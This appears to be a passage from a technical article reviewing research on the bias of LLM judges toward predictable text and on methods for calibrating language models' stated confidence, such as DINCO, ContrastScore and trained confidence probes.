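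Both judges had positive bias scores on every quality. With all five data-to-text qualities combined, the score was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. Bias was higher for relevance and data coverage than for fluency. Similarly, GPT-4's ratings of news summaries were closest to the experts' ratings on fluency. Predictable wording is weak evidence that a sentence includes every fact in the database.

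The bias score does not isolate how easily the judge itself predicts a text. OpenAI did not provide likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's, and GPT-3.5 still had a higher bias score than Llama 2. Its ratings may have depended on something that makes text predictable to most models, such as plain wording. Length could also affect the score, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which falls with every added token. If a judge failed to notice missing facts, it would overrate short texts that left some out, which would look like a preference for likely text.

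### Biased cases as examples in the prompt

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues showed the judge cases where it had been most biased, together with the human ratings. They chose the cases by

size of bias = |rescaled likelihood score + rescaled unfairness score|

where both scores now average 0 and run from −1 to 1. An unlikely text (−0.8) that the judge underrated (−0.6) gets 1.4. If the judge had overrated the same text (+0.6), it would get only 0.2, because that error goes against the bias. The eight cases with the highest values went into the prompt as examples. The judge had also seen eight examples before the correction, chosen at random, so the only difference was which examples it saw.

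The table shows bias scores and agreement with human ratings (also a rank correlation), before and after the correction.

| Task and quality | GPT-3.5: bias | GPT-3.5: agreement | Llama 2 13B: bias | Llama 2 13B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text, relevance | 0.43, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.38 | 0.28, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| Data-to-text, data coverage | 0.40, 0.32 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.24, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.25 |
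| Data-to-text, fluency | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.41, 0.55 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.33, 0.52 |
| Data-to-text, all five qualities | 0.38, 0.32 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.17, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.46 |
| Grammar correction, both qualities | 0.43, 0.37 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.48, 0.52 |

A judge that rated at random would have a bias score around zero, or below zero if people themselves preferred likely text, so a lower score could simply reflect noisier ratings. Overall agreement rose in both tasks, so noise does not explain the lower scores here. But GPT-3.5 kept most of its bias, and the changes in grammar correction were small and mostly not statistically significant.

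One corrected case was the sentence "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", about a company called MotorSport Vision. The sentence was among the least likely texts in the test set, ranking 541st of 568. People gave it 85 out of 100, while Llama 2 gave it 2.46 out of 5 before the correction and 4.32 after. The new rating is closer to the human one, though a strict reader might think the sentence deserved the lower rating for garbling the name.

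The method uses likelihood to choose its examples, so it targets predictability more directly than most corrections do. However, the judge was also badly wrong on these examples, and any eight examples of bad mistakes might have improved its judgments. Choosing examples by the size of the error alone would have tested this.

The correction requires human ratings for the task, and its examples take up space in every prompt, which makes it impractical for long documents. It could also lead a judge to mark down ordinary wording where that wording is a sign of quality. That doesn't seem to have happened with fluency in data-to-text, since both judges' agreement with people improved more on fluency than on any other quality.

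### Subtracting predictability from the score

A more direct approach is to measure how predictable an answer is and subtract that from its score. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, did this with two old OpenAI models. They scored answers by their probability under text-davinci-003, which had learned to follow instructions, and then subtracted the score from davinci-002, which had not:

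corrected score = score from instruction-trained model − α × score from base model

Both scores are on a common scale, and α sets the strength of the correction. A merely fluent answer should score well with both models, whereas an answer that does what the user asked should score higher with the instruction-trained one.

The correction was tested on LLMBar, a set of paired answers in which one follows the instruction better. LLMBar has an ordinary part and four adversarial parts, which are designed to mislead judges with answers that look good but don't follow the instruction. The correction raised average accuracy on the adversarial parts from 44% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the ordinary part hardly changed, going from 70.0% to 71.5%.

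The value of predictability as a cue depends on the test. The base model's scores alone picked the better answer in 64.5% of the ordinary pairs but only about 35% of the adversarial ones. Subtracting them therefore removes a misleading cue in the adversarial pairs but a somewhat useful one in the ordinary pairs. Accuracy fell on both sets once α exceeded 0.8, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that a judge should not ignore surface quality entirely.

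The loss could be greater for factual questions. A base model often assigns a higher probability to a true answer because it has learned the fact, and subtraction would remove that evidence along with the effect of smooth wording. LLMBar mainly tests whether answers follow instructions, so it would not reveal this loss.

Subtraction also requires token probabilities, which many developers of commercial models do not provide. For GPT-4, the researchers instead asked the model to rate surface quality separately and subtracted that rating. In the best of three versions, average accuracy on the adversarial parts rose from 59% to 66%, but accuracy on the ordinary part fell from 88.0% to 83.5%.

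Wang, Larionov and colleagues (2025), in *ContrastScore*, applied a similar idea to newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their method scores a text with a large model and a small one:

score = Σ log |p_large − 0.1 × p_small|

The score adds up a value for each token in the text. A token counts as 0.81 if both models give it a probability of 0.9, but as 0.89 if the larger model gives it 0.9 and the small model only 0.1, so the score slightly favours tokens that only the larger model predicts well. With Llama models of 8 and 3 billion parameters, the bias score on news summaries was 0.24, compared with 0.38 for the larger model alone, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

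We can infer little from these figures about judges that give verdicts, because a score built from token probabilities naturally favours probable text. More recent work on correcting such judges has concentrated on other biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) covers seven, including answer order and length, invented citations and professional formatting, but not predictability. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a style bias that varied widely before correction. It is unclear whether well-chosen examples would reduce a current judge's preference for predictable text.

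### Asking about rival answers

A model that is 90% sure of an answer should give every conflicting answer 10% or less. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) found that models often break this rule when they see each answer in a separate prompt. Its correction, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), has the model write some rival answers and rate each one separately, then divides the model's confidence in the original answer by the total.

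Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its answer and 0.8 and 0.7 to two rival answers. These add up to 2.4, so the corrected confidence is 0.9/2.4 = 0.375. If the model had assigned 0.05 to each rival, the total would be 1.0 and its confidence would stay at 0.9.

The division is meant to correct for what Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept a claim partly because it is in the prompt, especially when the model knows little about the subject. They assume that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence by a factor that is about the same for all answers to one question. Since the underlying confidences in a complete set of conflicting answers must add up to 1, the total of the stated confidences is an estimate of that factor.

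In a test for suggestibility, Qwen3-8B rated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. Its confidence in an answer was the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", when asked whether that answer was correct. If the model recognised when it didn't know, its total confidence across the ten answers should be close to 1 on questions it got right and close to 0 on those it got wrong. The total was close to 0 for some of the questions it got wrong, but both the mean and the median were higher for those questions than for the ones it got right. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on harder questions.

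This shows that models accept too many conflicting answers when they are likely to be wrong. It does not show that seeing a claim in the prompt causes this, since a model might find all the candidates plausible for some other reason. The correction uses the same total either way.

### The full formula

Simple division goes wrong when rivals overlap. If two of them are the same answer in different words, the total counts it twice, and a rival that is compatible with the original answer should not count at all. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore use a small language model trained to detect whether one statement implies or contradicts another, and give each rival c two weights:

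uniqueness(c) = 1 / Σ P(c′ implies c), summed over all rivals c′, including c itself

conflict(c) = [P(original contradicts c) + P(c contradicts original)] / 2

With f for the model's confidence and c₀ for the original answer, the total and the normalised confidence are

total = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × uniqueness(c) × conflict(c))

normalised confidence = f(c₀) / total

Because the divisor is at least 1, division can lower confidence but never raise it. In the earlier example, if the two rivals were rewordings of each other, each would have a uniqueness of 0.5. The total would fall to 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.35 = 1.65, and the normalised confidence would be 0.55.

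The last step adds self-consistency, the share of repeated attempts in which the model gives the same answer:

DINCO confidence = ½ × normalised confidence + ½ × self-consistency

If the rivals do conflict and four of the six answers match (the original and five more attempts), the result is (0.375 + 0.667)/2, or about 0.52. Wang and Stengel-Eskin included self-consistency because the answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, the two were the same on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

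One question asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" and rated it at 100%, but also gave 100% to a bomb and to a stash of drugs. Two alternative answers about jars of pickles counted for roughly half each because they overlapped, and "A secret weapon" counted for almost nothing because a gun could be one. The total was 5.91, which brought the normalised confidence in "A gun" down to 17%. The reference answer was "A machine gun", so the model's answer was at least nearly right, but the original 100% rating gave little reason to trust it.

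### What the division achieves

The table gives expected calibration error, followed by AUROC. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band, so lower is better. Qwen and Gemma answered TriviaQA questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini answered the harder SimpleQA questions without answer options.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
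|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of its answer | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.300, 0.702 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.409, 0.617 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.149, 0.819 | 0.252, 0.790 | 0.263, 0.800 | 0.098, 0.773 |
| Self-consistency | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.303, 0.713 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.170, 0.748 |
| Normalised confidence | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.218, 0.791 | 0.164, 0.729 | 0.105, 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.097, 0.879 | 0.121, 0.817 | 0.089, 0.786 | 0.088, 0.762 |

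DINCO had the lowest calibration error for all four models, and it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the models' own ratings did. On SimpleQA, though, the plain probability of the answer, which is the fluency-like measure, separated them just as well. For GPT-4.1, its AUROC was 0.800, compared with 0.786 for DINCO. DINCO's scores there were still closer to the true share of right answers. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception on calibration, with an error of 0.177 for DINCO and 0.104 for the probability of the answer.

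The ratings in the table are probabilities of "Yes", not strictly verbal confidence. When the models wrote a percentage instead, DINCO still reduced calibration error on TriviaQA by an average of 0.196. Asking a model to list ten guesses with probabilities in a single reply worked badly, with an AUROC of 0.604 for Qwen3-8B. With all the candidates in one reply, a model can make the probabilities add up without identifying the right answer, so the list doesn't show the inconsistency that DINCO measures.

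DINCO used ten calls to the model, five for rival answers and five for repeated answers, and did better than self-consistency with 100 calls, which took 7.6 times as much computation. Extra attempts give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, but they do not help if the answer it usually repeats is wrong. Asking about a rival answer can reveal that the model would have accepted something else.

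Results were more mixed for long answers. The researchers split 183 biographies written by Qwen3-8B into single claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. Calibration error was 0.076 for DINCO and 0.162 for self-consistency, but the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.767 and 0.771.

DINCO lowers a model's confidence in an answer when the model also accepts rival answers, whether the cause is familiarity, a plausible-looking question or a habit of saying yes. It never measures how predictable the answer's wording is, so it reduces inflated confidence without identifying the cause. It does not correct a firm misconception. If a model gives Sydney 0.95 as the capital of Australia and Canberra 0.05, the total is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. Self-consistency will not help either if the model answers "Sydney" every time.

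Ten calls also take far more computation than one rating, but only 32% more than ten repeated answers, or 10% more if the model writes and rates each rival in one conversation. The method works less well without access to token probabilities. GPT-4.1's AUROC was then 0.605, lower than the 0.644 of its uncorrected ratings.

The division can also lower justified confidence, because it assumes that only one answer is right. If a question asks for one of a celebrity's children, naming another child might count as contradicting a correct answer. The weights prevent this only if the smaller model classifies the two answers as compatible. Removing the weights raised the calibration error of Qwen3-8B's normalised confidence from 0.171 to 0.358.

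### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A developer can train a model to report its confidence better instead of correcting the reports afterwards. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They trained only a small set of added weights and a probe that read a number between 0 and 1 from the model's last layer.

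Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics that were not in the training data. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of a written percentage, but the models had clearly learned something, and the researchers wanted to know what.

They compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency:

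consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when a model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all the probability on one option. A model that puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, so a confident error can have the same consistency as a confident correct answer.

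On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted less than the 25% it would get by guessing. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

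Yax and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic models trained on eight types of problem, including easy addition and harder multiplication, and were tested on easy multiplication. The medical models trained on subjects like surgery and were tested on ophthalmology. When the arithmetic models were tested on science and medicine, their predictions also followed consistency more than accuracy. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the predictions tended to be to consistency.

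The models therefore seem to learn two signals. The first is a record of which kinds of question they usually get right, which an outside observer could also compile. It develops later in training and applies only to similar questions. The second is how strongly the model favours one option. It appears early and carries over to new subjects, but it fails when the model strongly favours a wrong answer. Yax and colleagues doubt that such training gives models a general ability to detect confident errors, since a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Koriat's account of human confidence implies the same limit for people.

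This training targets correctness rather than predictability. On unfamiliar subjects, however, it leaves the model relying on how concentrated its own probabilities are, which is close to the fluency-like signal that a correction might be meant to replace. Consistency is still useful evidence on questions where the model is usually right. The training needs thousands of questions with known answers. The model also can't answer questions while the added weights are active, so a developer has to switch them off when it needs to answer. The models were fairly small and answered without written reasoning, so larger ones that reason first might learn something different.

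### Training confidence on repeated answers

A probe is useful only to someone with access to the model's internal activity, and ordinary users see only the text. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to improve the confidence that Gemma 3 4B states in its text. Before training, the model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia answers, and its reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on its middle layer reached 0.837, so the model's internal activity contained much better information than its stated confidence.

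Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set its confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained Gemma to give its most common answer along with that target. To avoid teaching it false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right.

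AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and near-maximum confidence became slightly more common. The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Gemma had answered 963 of the original questions correctly every time and had never answered 729 of them correctly. Most of the remaining targets were therefore 95%, and the model could fit them by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then trained Gemma on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 from the model's uncertainty about its first answer token. A control trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning a format. But Gemma now reported either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, so the reports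 helped separate right answers from wrong ones but were not well calibrated.

Despite the paper's title, the targets came from more than self-consistency, which requires no answer key. Cacioli used an answer key to count how many of the repeated answers were correct. The paper gives an AUROC of 0.999 for this count, but the count is very close to the thing it is supposed to predict, and nobody could compute it for a new question. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's experiments, ordinary self-consistency reached 0.713 for the same model on TriviaQA. The trained confidence therefore compares well with a method that anyone could use, and the 0.999 is not a fair benchmark for it.

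Like DINCO, this training addresses uninformative confidence in general rather than predictability in particular. It needs 20,000 marked answers once, and each rating then takes a single call. In this experiment, the training lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, and the two-valued output no longer distinguished questions Gemma usually got right from those it always got right.

It is also uncertain how far the improvement carries over to other questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions absent from training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, which fits Yax and colleagues' finding that a model's ability to judge its own accuracy does not extend far beyond its training data. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a surprising gain from training on 2,000 trivia questions. Training had shortened the format of Gemma's answers, which Cacioli suggests may have made the model's existing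 knowledge easier to use.
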